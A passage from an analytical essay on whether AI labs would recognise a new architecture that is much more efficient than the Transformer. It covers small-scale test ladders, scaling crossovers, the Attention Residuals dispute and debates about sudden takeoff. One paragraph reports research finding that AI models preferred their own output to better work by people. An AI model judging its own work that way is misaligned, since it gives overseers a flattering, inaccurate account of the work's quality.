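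In recognizing a new architecture, x matters more than σ. With a ratio of 1 to 3, research compute would equal a third of a frontier run. That is enough for three tests at a tenth of the run's size, 33 at a hundredth, or 333 at a thousandth. Better methods of extrapolating from small tests would therefore let a lab test ideas sooner, even if it bought no more chips. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which is reasonable for their question but leaves open how quickly labs would recognize a new architecture.

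### Progress continued while large experiments became scarcer

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that near-frontier experiments are unlikely to be a hard limit. It suggests that researchers might learn enough from tests that use a steadily smaller fraction of a lab's compute. It also points out that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. It argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments had been the bottleneck, but progress did not slow.

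This argument depends on measured progress reflecting new discoveries, but part of that progress may reflect growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. If a lab adopted the Transformer and then discovered nothing else, its measured efficiency relative to the LSTM would still rise as it trained larger models. Discoveries could therefore have slowed while measured progress stayed steady, so the record doesn't show that labs managed equally well with fewer large experiments.

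The shortage may have eased since then. Epoch AI notes that training runs began growing more slowly around the time of GPT-5 while companies kept building data centres, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run. A lab in that position can fit more large tests between frontier runs, at least until the runs start growing quickly again.

A shortage of large experiments should also matter less for a breakthrough than for ordinary progress. A lab may need several careful large-scale runs to tell a 1.2x gain from noise. A tenfold gain would be obvious in one test of 10^25 FLOP, because the new design would match an old one trained with 10^26 FLOP. A lab that could run only five such tests a year would still find the breakthrough quickly if it used one of them on the new design.

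### Which designs get a place

A lab that can afford a test may not run it. Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs may prefer proven methods because a failure costs more when the training run is larger. Labs with less compute have a stronger reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. Epoch AI's examples include DeepSeek, which developed a form of attention that needs less memory. A breakthrough might therefore begin at a lab that can't afford to confirm it, in which case the largest labs wouldn't test it until they heard about it.

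Google hasn't adopted one idea of this kind from the Gemini project. In the conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the project's leads, said Dean had long wanted to build something more flexible than today's models. Kavukcuoglu had also expected less regular architectures by now, but said the group's experiments favoured the current approach. Dean still found the idea interesting, but said, "What we are doing seems to be working quite well."

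The idea has an influential supporter in Dean, who is Google's chief scientist. The negative experimental results may have been correct. The idea is also a general direction rather than a finished design, so there may be no working version for Google to recognise. Still, Dean's remark fits the argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that labs have little reason to pursue alternatives while their current models keep improving.

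Hardware also limits the choice of design. Shazeer told Patel that algorithms have followed the hardware. Current chips do arithmetic very efficiently and move data less efficiently, so designs built on large matrix multiplications do well. Dean added that if the reverse were true, AI systems would make many more lookups in very large memories. A design that relied on such lookups might be slow and expensive on today's chips at every size, in which case a lab that compared designs by cost would reject it.

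Developing a chip for the new architecture would take much longer than the tests. Dean put the usual time at about 18 months for design and another four for manufacturing. So a large lab may well recognise a breakthrough within months if the architecture runs efficiently on the chips it owns, but an architecture that needs different chips could take about two years to show its full value.

### What automation would speed up

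AI systems already do part of this research, and Dean hopes they will do much more. He told Patel that researchers could steer an automated search instead of supervising every experiment, and that making the process 100 times faster would be extremely useful. Shazeer replied that experiments at the largest scale wouldn't speed up.

The ladder of tests above shows how much that exception matters. If the tests take six weeks to run and people need another twelve to prepare and interpret them, speeding up the human work a hundredfold would cut the total from 18 weeks to just over six. To go faster than that, the lab would have to use more chips at once or rely on smaller tests.

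Forethought calculates a similar limit for research as a whole, using the same formula as Whitfill and Wu with equal weights for compute and labour. With compute fixed and unlimited AI researchers, progress could be about 30 times as fast as today if ρ is −0.2, but only about six times as fast if it is −0.4, a value based on American manufacturing. Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely. If Whitfill and Wu's second model were right and σ were close to zero, the extra researchers would hardly speed up progress.

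Automation could even increase the number of designs waiting for large tests. Suppose AI agents raise the number of designs that get the smallest test from 1,000 to 100,000, and the same proportion survives each stage. The lab then has 500 candidates for the largest test, and testing them all would use as much compute as five frontier runs. To benefit from the extra ideas, the lab needs to get better at judging which ones to test at larger scale.

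Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems can do a good deal of the work but are weaker at this kind of judgement. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. It found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

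An agent with those habits would be useful for running thousands of small tests, but it might overlook the one surprising result that deserved a larger run. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* had a similar weakness. It rechecked its old settings at a larger size only when a person told it to.

Automated discovery has also produced only modest gains in at least one well-known case. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut language models' training time by 1%. The improvement held in real training, not just in small tests, but it is tiny compared with a tenfold gain. The leads interviewed by The Transcript Desk expect agents to produce significant components of Gemini by 2027, with researchers guiding them. Dean told Patel that people would still decide which of the agents' changes to include in the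 core code. So even if the search were highly automated, recognition would depend partly on whether those people believed a surprising result.

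## The case that a breakthrough could be missed and then adopted suddenly

Proponents of this view accept that a rich lab could train almost any design at large scale, but they doubt that it would pick the right one. A design that fails small tests rarely gets a large run, so a wrong rejection can go unnoticed for years. A good design can fail these tests because its advantage appears only above a certain scale, because it needs different settings from those the lab uses for every candidate, or because the lab measures the wrong thing.

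### Designs that win only in large runs

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the best architecture could change with scale. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search produced in 2019. The table compares it with the ordinary Transformer on loss and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

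| Size | Transformer loss | Evolved loss | Transformer SuperGLUE | Evolved SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

A lab that compared SuperGLUE scores at only the two smallest sizes would have chosen the Evolved Transformer over the ordinary Transformer, which scored higher at every larger size. If the lab had already been using the Evolved Transformer, it would have rejected the ordinary one, a false negative.

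The example is fairly weak, because the early leads of 0.2 and 0.9 points could easily be luck. Tay and colleagues also fitted a trend line to each design and found that the ordinary Transformer generally improved fastest with scale. No other design was on course to overtake it, so the study shows that rankings can change but doesn't contain a missed breakthrough.

The Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), is a clearer case. It cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Convolutional networks, the competing approach, slide small filters across the picture, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A Vision Transformer has to learn this from examples, so it is at a disadvantage when examples are few.

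When the researchers trained both kinds of network on about 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformers scored a few percentage points lower than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images the two were roughly level, and with 300 million the Vision Transformers did better. The best one reached 88.6% accuracy on a standard test, against 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter as much compute to train.

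Google could observe this crossover because it owned a private collection of 300 million labelled images. A group with only the small public dataset would have had good reason to prefer convolutional networks. But Google's researchers ran the small and large tests for the same paper, so the poor results on small datasets didn't delay them.

Part of the crossover also came from the training settings. Two months later, Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a Vision Transformer on the small dataset alone, with heavier distortion of the training images and other changes. It reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for a network of the same size in Google's paper. A design can therefore seem to need far more data than it does if its training settings don't suit it.

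### What a crossover looks like on a test ladder

Scaling laws show how bad a late-blooming breakthrough would look in a small test. Suppose the old and new designs both follow scaling laws with the same floor, but the new one has a larger exponent α, so its loss falls faster. If C* is the crossover, the compute-equivalent gain at compute C is:

gain = (C / C*)^k, where k = (α_new − α_old) / α_old

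Suppose the crossover is at 10^24 FLOP and the new design has a tenfold gain in a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP. Then k is one third. If α is 0.093 for the old design, as Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, it has to be 0.124 for the new one. These are the gains a lab would find on a ladder like the one described earlier:

| Compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.1 |
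| 10^23 | 0.46 |
| 10^25 | 2.2 |
| 10^27 | 10 |

At the smallest scale tested, the new design does only as well as the old one would with a tenth of the compute. A lab that advances only the winners of each round to larger tests would drop it after the first round.

A lab that also ran the second test, which still needs little compute, would see the gain rise from 0.1 to 0.46 and could extend that trend to predict the crossover. So a crossover would cause labs to miss a breakthrough only if they compared designs at just one size, or if the small runs showed no trend to extend. The second possibility is more worrying, because a design might do equally poorly in every small run and improve only once the network is large enough to use some new ability. Fitting curves to the small runs would not predict that improvement.

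### Attention Residuals and the shared recipe

Testing every design with the same settings can put one that needs different settings at a disadvantage. A recent dispute over a technique called Attention Residuals shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened.

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. Every earlier output has the same weight in that total. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, replaced the total with a weighted average in *Attention Residuals* (2026). Each layer learns a list of numbers, w, and uses it to score every earlier output v_i:

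score_i = w · norm(v_i)

Here "norm" rescales the output to a standard size, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The network turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a layer can draw heavily on one earlier layer and almost ignore another.

The Kimi Team first tried this in five small networks that used 194 to 528 million parameters per token. The loss fell by 0.02 to 0.03 at every size. A version that groups layers into blocks to save memory matched a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute. The team then trained a network with 48 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the baseline on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 36.9% to 44.4%.

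Two months later, Zhao and colleagues included the technique in their comparison of Transformer modifications and found that it scored 6.1 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 points below at 3 billion. At the smaller size, its loss was 0.33 higher than the baseline's, a difference more than ten times as large as the improvement the Kimi Team had found.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains may be specific to larger mixture-of-experts networks. But the Kimi Team's small networks also gained, and by the usual estimate of training compute, training them took between 4.5 × 10^19 and 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The 1.2-billion-parameter run that went badly used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, well within that range.

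Two other groups have since found gains. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) tested the technique in networks of half a billion parameters without mixture-of-experts layers. The loss fell from 2.997 to 2.973, averaged over three runs that varied by only about 0.001. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team at Yandex, 2026) reports a loss reduction of about 0.017 in networks of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

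| Test | Network | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Attention Residuals* | 194–528 million active parameters, mixture of experts | −0.02 to −0.03 |
| Su | 0.5 billion parameters, no experts | −0.024 |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | 5–15 billion parameters | −0.017 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, no experts | +0.33 |

The groups used different data, so the sizes are only roughly comparable, but one result is clearly out of line with the rest.

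### Telling a missed gain from a different implementation

Zhao and colleagues write that they checked their version line by line against the original and that a coding error doesn't explain the result. But their published formula differs from the Kimi Team's in two ways. They start w at small random values, although *Attention Residuals* says it must start at zero to keep training stable. They also divide each score by the square root of the network's width, which the original doesn't do.

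Neither change would obviously do so much damage. In a network 2,048 numbers wide, the division shrinks the random starting scores to about 0.02, so the starting weights are within a few percent of equal. Equal weights should behave almost like an ordinary running total, because a standard Transformer rescales its values before each layer uses them. The division also makes the weights change more slowly, but a network whose weights barely moved should still end up close to the baseline. The cause may be something else, such as the optimizer, the learning rate or the exact set of outputs that the code averages.

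A few experiments that need little compute could show why the other group's test failed. The Kimi Team has published its code, so someone could run it with that group's data and settings. If the loss dropped below the baseline, the earlier failure came from the group's implementation. If it didn't, they could change the optimizer and the learning rate one at a time to find out which one the technique depends on.

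Third, the deficit of a design approaching its crossover should shrink with each larger run, but here it grew slightly, from 6.1 points to 6.7. This growth and the gains that others found in small networks make a crossover an unlikely explanation.

Hyper-Connections, which keeps several running totals side by side, had a similar history. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, it lost 2.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down in training at 3 billion. They tested a simplified version because their shared code gave no access to the layer inputs that the full design mixes. A later variant, mHC, beat the baseline at all five sizes the Kimi Team tested. DeepSeek's V4 model uses mHC, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

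This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a radically new architecture. Both techniques change only how layers pass information to one another, yet a standard testbed failed to show their value. A design that replaced more of the Transformer would fit the testbed less well, so researchers would have to leave out or adapt more of the design to test it.

The bad result did little to delay adoption. In July 2026, four months after the original paper and two months after the negative test, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) describes Attention Residuals as one of the model's two main architectural updates. According to Raschka, Moonshot's technical report shows small but consistent improvements for about 4% more training cost. Yandex adopted the technique too. Both companies relied on their own experiments, so an outside group's false negative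 had little effect on them. A false negative would matter far more if it occurred inside the only lab with a working version.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

Small tests usually measure loss, because benchmark scores are noisy in weak models. The Yandex team found a problem with relying on loss when it used small runs to choose a learning rate and a batch size, the amount of data a network processes between updates to its weights. When it halved the recommended batch size as a check, the model improved on ten benchmarks and got worse on one.

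The team then ranked its models by loss and by average benchmark score, and compared the two rankings. When it measured loss on held-out documents from the training data, which is the usual practice, agreement was only 42%. If that figure is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, loss predicted the benchmark ranking no better than chance. Loss on a selected set of code gave 94% agreement, and loss on selected web pages gave 87%.

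These models differed in training settings, not architecture, and the team chose the better datasets partly because they agreed with benchmarks. But Tay and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between architectures. At the middle size, the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, had a better loss than the Universal Transformer (1.83 versus 1.91) but a worse SuperGLUE score (62.9 versus 67.9). A lab that kept only the design with the lower loss would have dropped the one that did better on SuperGLUE.

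Small-scale benchmark scores can also mislead. At about 750 million parameters, a Transformer with gated layers scored 74.3 on SuperGLUE, four points below the ordinary Transformer. At 2.9 billion parameters, it scored 82.9, 1.4 points above the ordinary one. The gated layers are close relatives of SwiGLU, which is now standard. A lab that tested only up to the smaller size might have dropped them because of their SuperGLUE score, even though their loss was already lower than the ordinary Transformer's.

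The choice of test data can also determine which design does better. kindxiaoming's *When does Kimi's "Attention Residuals" work?* compared the technique with ordinary residual connections on artificial data that ranged from random to highly structured. Attention Residuals did better on structured data but worse on random data, which a network can only memorise. These were toy networks, but the experiment suggests how researchers could reject a design that is better at finding patterns if their test mostly requires memorisation.

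Labs can reduce this kind of error by measuring performance in several ways, but they have to know what to look for. A new architecture's main advantage might be something that current tests hardly cover, such as learning from very few examples or continuing to learn after training. Its loss on ordinary text might then be mediocre at every model size a lab tried.

### From rejection to sudden adoption

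A breakthrough would go unused for years only if every lab that could afford a large training run made the same mistake. This is more likely than it sounds, because labs train similar Transformers with similar optimizers and judge them by similar measures. A design that fails in one lab because it doesn't suit these methods will probably fail in the others. A published failure may also discourage people from trying the design.

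The delay could end if a researcher finds the missing setting or a lab with spare chips takes a chance on a large run. Labs also make their small tests bigger as their frontier runs grow, so these tests eventually reach a crossover that was once beyond their scale.

Adoption could then be fast, because a working version of the design would already exist and labs would already own enough chips to train it at full size. A single convincing large run would remove the doubt that had kept labs from adopting it. Other labs would hear of the result, as they did with OpenAI's reasoning models, and could follow within months. People outside the labs would see no progress on the design for years, and then a jump.

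### Would anyone pay for a weak early version?

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a written debate about sudden jumps in AI progress with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. Christiano had argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects on the world.

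Yudkowsky replied that a weaker version may well come first without attracting investment. If it isn't good enough to make money or impress people, it remains a curiosity. Investment then begins only when a much better version appears, so the technology seems to the rest of the world to come from nowhere.

Christiano answered that this kind of neglect is typical of small fields. When a technology is worth a lot of money and many capable people are working on it, even a modest improvement is worth funding, so somebody will find and develop the weaker version. He expected this to be true of AI well before it became transformative.

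The history of Attention Residuals gives some support to both views. DenseFormer, an earlier technique from 2024, also gave each layer a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, but its weights were the same for every input. In the Kimi Team's test, it did not improve on the baseline, with a loss of 1.767 against 1.766. Attention Residuals, whose weights depend on the input, lowered the loss to 1.737. As Yudkowsky would predict, DenseFormer's result gave little sign of how well the later version would work.

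But researchers returned to the idea within two years, and a large lab built it into its main model for a gain of about 1.25x. Progress also continued in steps. Su, an independent researcher, found that scoring the earlier outputs with only an eighth of their numbers lowered the loss from 2.973 to 2.944, which more than doubled the original improvement. This is much closer to Christiano's picture of a crowded field in which people pick up small gains.

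Christiano's argument assumes that the weak version looks at least slightly useful, but a design tested below its crossover looks worse than what people already have. In the example above, a lab that tested the future breakthrough at 10^21 FLOP would conclude that the design wasted nine-tenths of the compute. More money in the field wouldn't make that result more attractive, though it would pay for more people who might try the design anyway.

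### Byrnes and Greenblatt on a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes a more extreme claim in *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement* (2025). He expects language models to be replaced by a new paradigm, meaning a different way of learning and not just a better network design. He guesses that once this paradigm first looks impressive, reaching superintelligence may take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. If the work could be divided evenly, a team of 60 could do 30 person-years in six months.

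Byrnes expects such a short gap because the new AI, unlike language models, wouldn't learn by imitating people. Language models can write good code or explain physics because their training data contains so much human thought, so they became useful long before they could match people at working things out for themselves. The new AI would have to discover most of what it knew. Byrnes argues that by the time it could do anything impressive, it would already have nearly everything it needed to go much further. Until then, language models would do better at almost every task, and most people would consider the new approach irrelevant.

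This adds a specific mechanism to Yudkowsky's point. Weak versions of the new paradigm would exist, but they would have to compete with language models that had already absorbed a large part of human knowledge.

In the reply mentioned earlier, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects weaker versions to come first. Greenblatt adds that the new paradigm would still take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the range of human ability. If developers combined an early version with language models, it would not have to beat them to be worth using, which answers Byrnes's claim that it would look irrelevant. But this works only if developers can usefully attach part of the new method to a language model, which might not be possible with a completely different way of learning.

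Greenblatt also expects the new paradigm to work first with a lot of compute. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may eventually need very little. Greenblatt replies that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. A less efficient algorithm could make up for its faults with more chips, so the world would see the new paradigm before the efficient version existed.

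This reply is persuasive if labs are willing to pay for the expensive version. A method that works only with a great deal of compute will look bad in small tests, so Greenblatt's argument assumes that labs would approve a large run despite the false negatives that could hide a breakthrough. A lab might do so because the theory was convincing or because the trend across small runs was good, but it couldn't rely on the individual small results.

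Byrnes's scenario depends much less on unreliable tests. A paradigm that needed little compute would show its strength in a small run as soon as somebody had the right algorithm, so researchers could recognize it almost immediately. The surprise would be how quickly they went from an unimpressive algorithm to a powerful one. Better small-scale testing could identify a good architecture that labs had wrongly rejected, but it would give little warning of an algorithm that nobody had yet made to work.

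## Whether a large advantage shows up in small tests

A small test can reveal a breakthrough only if the new design is already better at that size by more than chance would explain. Most of the evidence that small tests mislead concerns gains well under twofold, so it may not apply to a tenfold gain.

### Signal and noise

Suppose loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a round value for a scaling law without a floor. At the same compute, a design with a compute-equivalent gain of G then lowers the loss by this fraction:

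fall in loss = 1 − G^(−0.05)

A tenfold gain cuts the loss by 10.9%, and a 1.2x gain cuts it by 0.9%.

Whether a lab would notice an advantage depends on how much results vary between runs of the same design. *Three-Phase Transformer* reports five runs of a 5.5-million-parameter model that differed only in their starting values. Their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) averaged 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046. That corresponds to a loss of 2.63, with a standard deviation of about 0.003.

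*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger spread of 0.0082 across five runs of a model with 300 million parameters. The runs varied both the starting values and the order of the training data. Varying only one of the two still gave a spread of more than 0.007, so a lab can't remove much of the noise by keeping the data order constant.

Both runs in a comparison are noisy, so the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.4 times that of a single run. The table shows the fall in loss divided by this larger standard deviation. The last column assumes a loss of 3.5 for the larger model.

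| Gain | Fall in loss | Signal ÷ noise, 5.5 million parameters | Signal ÷ noise, 300 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.9% | 5 | 3 |
| 2x | 3.4% | 19 | 10 |
| 10x | 10.9% | 61 | 33 |

A tenfold gain would be unmistakable in a single pair of runs. Even a 1.2x gain would usually show, so chance is probably not the main reason that small improvements in loss fail to hold up. The signal is weaker if the scaling law has a floor. With the floor of 1.9 and exponent of 0.093 used earlier, the ratios for the smaller model drop to about 30 for a tenfold gain and less than 3 for a 1.2x gain.

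Benchmark scores are much noisier. When Zhao and colleagues gave their baseline about 2.5 times the compute, its average score rose by 1.6 points. At that rate, a tenfold gain would add about 4 points and a 1.2x gain about 0.3. Their noise floor was 0.21 points, so a 1.2x gain would be hard to tell from chance, but a tenfold gain would still be clear.

On a single benchmark, variation between runs could hide even a tenfold gain. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) found that the standard deviation between runs of a billion-parameter model could reach 2 points of accuracy. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found large swings in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run used the data in the same order. A lab therefore needs to average many benchmarks or repeat its runs.

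Poor settings are a greater danger than chance. Gundlach and colleagues tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, on a small LSTM. The network reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout that an older study recommended and 5.9 without it. Closing that gap by scaling alone would take about eight times the compute on their fitted curve for LSTMs, so one wrong setting can hide most of a tenfold gain.

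### The Transformer against the LSTM

The best way to test whether a breakthrough shows up in small runs is to repeat a past breakthrough at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017.

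The Transformer had a 7.9x advantage at a loss of 5.3, which it reached with only about 10^15 FLOP, and a 29x advantage at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, the estimated gain is about 77x.

The gain grows with compute because the Transformer's scaling exponent (0.093) is larger than the LSTM's (0.067). These exponents make k about 0.39 in the earlier formula for a design with a crossover, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The same formula puts the crossover near 6 × 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 could perform in about a fiftieth of a second. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that for ordinary text the Transformer was already ahead in any test a researcher would bother to run.

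A lab could therefore have recognised the Transformer's advantage with very little compute, because a gain of 7.9x is far above the noise and close to the threshold for a breakthrough. But the 2017 estimate of the gain is about ten times as large. A lab that took 7.9x as the final figure would have been right to adopt the design, but would have greatly underestimated its gain at scale.

There are reasons to doubt the exact numbers:

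- Each update to the LSTM traced errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage. This follows an older recipe for LSTMs, but it may have put them at a disadvantage.
- Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they say that a more extensive search for good settings might narrow the gap.
- The experiments are tiny, and the largest estimates come from extending the curves far beyond them. At the compute of 2023 models, about 10^22 FLOP, moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer comes out at 352x.

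Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this kind of extrapolation as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and notes that the rate at which an advantage grows could change with scale. These objections apply mainly to the estimates for large models. The 7.9x and 29x gains lie within the range of the experiments, although poor settings for the LSTM could have inflated them.

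Most later changes to the Transformer, by contrast, gave roughly the same benefit at every size tested. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them at once (the activation function, the way the network rescales its values, the method of marking word order and the learning-rate schedule), the scaling exponent barely moved, from 0.093 to 0.089.

Small tests can still mislead labs about such changes, because the gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured the four changes separately and found gains that should have combined to 3.55x, but the actual combined gain was 1.33x. A lab that multiplied together a year of small gains could believe in a large improvement that didn't exist. This mistake is less likely with a single change worth 10x, because one comparison measures the whole gain.

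### Large gains that small runs did not show

Language models have also had a large gain that was invisible in small runs, although it came from a rule for using compute and not from an architecture. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for dividing training compute between model size and data, but it put too much into size. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a rule now called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained.

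Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the cost of the mistake, on the assumption that labs had followed the 2020 rule exactly. It gives these gains for switching to the corrected rule:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the corrected rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0x |
| 10^20 | 1.2x |
| 10^21 | 1.8x |
| 10^22 | 3.4x |
| 10^23 | 7.3x |

A lab that compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. On this account, researchers found the mistake fairly soon after it started to matter.

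Better small experiments might have helped. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original models, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training. A lab could have corrected the last two without a larger run.

Reasoning models are a more worrying example. Developers train them by having a model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the successful attempts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this works only if the model already succeeds often enough. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of the problems produce a success to reinforce, compared with 97% if it succeeds one time in five.

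The method could therefore look useless in a small model and work very well in a large one, with no trend in the small runs to predict the improvement. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI similarly says that reasoning training and training from human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

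A lab can try a new form of reinforcement learning on a large model it already has, often for much less than the model cost to train. But testing a new architecture at that size usually requires training a large model from scratch.

### Did the biggest advances need large experiments?

Josephson argues that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The argument draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), written with Sanderson, Foley and colleagues. The paper distinguishes compute-independent advances, which give a similar gain at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which give little benefit or even do harm in small runs but help a great deal in large ones.

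They classify the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention (in which each word attends to only some earlier words) as compute-dependent. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains to advances of this kind. If that is right and future breakthroughs are similar, labs that rely on small tests will keep missing them.

Ryan Greenblatt disagrees about what this history shows. A gain that grows with scale can still be easy to find in small experiments, and recognition depends on how easy it is to find. He argues that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention using about 10^19 FLOP or less, roughly seven orders of magnitude less compute than current frontier runs.

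Evidence from the Transformer supports Greenblatt. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at 20x to 50x, based on the original 2017 translation experiments. The smaller Transformer in those experiments used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the best comparable rival used 7.7 × 10^19, 23 times as much. At the speed assumed earlier for the test ladder, that Transformer run would take about three hours on one H100. The Grok 4 run used about 150 million times as much compute as the smaller Transformer did.

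Sanderson and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes, so the crossover may depend on the task. But "Attention Is All You Need" used far less compute than a modern frontier run to show that the Transformer was better.

Multi-query attention differs because it is mainly meant to make a finished model faster, not to lower its loss. To produce each new word, a Transformer uses stored information about the earlier words. It normally stores a separate set for each of its "heads", the parallel units that carry out attention, but with multi-query attention all the heads share one set. In a model with 32 heads, this makes the stored information 32 times smaller, which anyone can calculate without training a model.

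The benefit also appeared in the original small experiments. The time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a twelvefold improvement, while translation quality stayed about the same. Researchers who looked only at loss or training time would have seen no advantage. As Greenblatt suggests, people in 2019 may not have cared much about generation speed.

Mixture-of-experts is less clear. Sanderson and colleagues say its greatest benefits appear above 10^23 FLOP, but acknowledge that it was already useful in much smaller models. Cygan and Jaszczur, who helped develop scaling laws for these designs, report that the designs' efficiency advantage over ordinary networks grows with model size and training budget. Estimates of the advantage vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use 2x, while Forethought cites other work that puts it at 7x for 10^22 FLOP and 20x for 10^20. An advantage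 that grows with scale but is already present at 10^20 FLOP would show up in the smaller runs of a large lab's test ladder.

### What the new experiments add

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests, using versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps and estimated its compute-equivalent gain. They did not test mixture-of-experts or compare the Transformer with an older architecture. The table shows their results.

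| Change | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |

FlashAttention computes the same attention step faster. The two compute-dependent changes harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one, which fits the theory. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by about half, when it should have stayed roughly constant. The two model sizes are too close together to establish a trend in either direction.

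The results for the larger model also contradict each other. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, much lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's method, a design that beats the baseline's final loss must have a gain of at least 1, yet the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, but the discrepancy is smaller. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to clearly useful when the model roughly doubled in size, which would be a crossover, but if the gains are correct, it only stopped being harmful.

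These experiments therefore do little to settle the dispute. Older results support Greenblatt's view that small runs could reveal the largest advances and Josephson's view that the gains grew with scale. Josephson concedes that "mid-scale" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s probably give labs enough information to find promising designs. If so, much of the disagreement is about what counts as a large experiment.

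The list of past breakthroughs is also biased. Researchers know about the Transformer because it did well enough in its first tests for people to pursue it. If a design lost all its small tests and nobody trained it at scale, it would not be on the list. So although some very large advantages have appeared early, the list can't be used to estimate how many don't.

Advantages like the Transformer's should gradually become easier to see as compute grows. Forethought argues that even a very badly built Transformer would now obviously beat an LSTM. At the estimated gain of 77x, a Transformer that wasted 90% of its compute would still be ahead by almost 8x. At the scale where the gain is 7.9x, the same waste would have made it look slightly worse than the LSTM. A lab's larger tests can therefore reveal an advantage that poor engineering or chance could hide in smaller ones.

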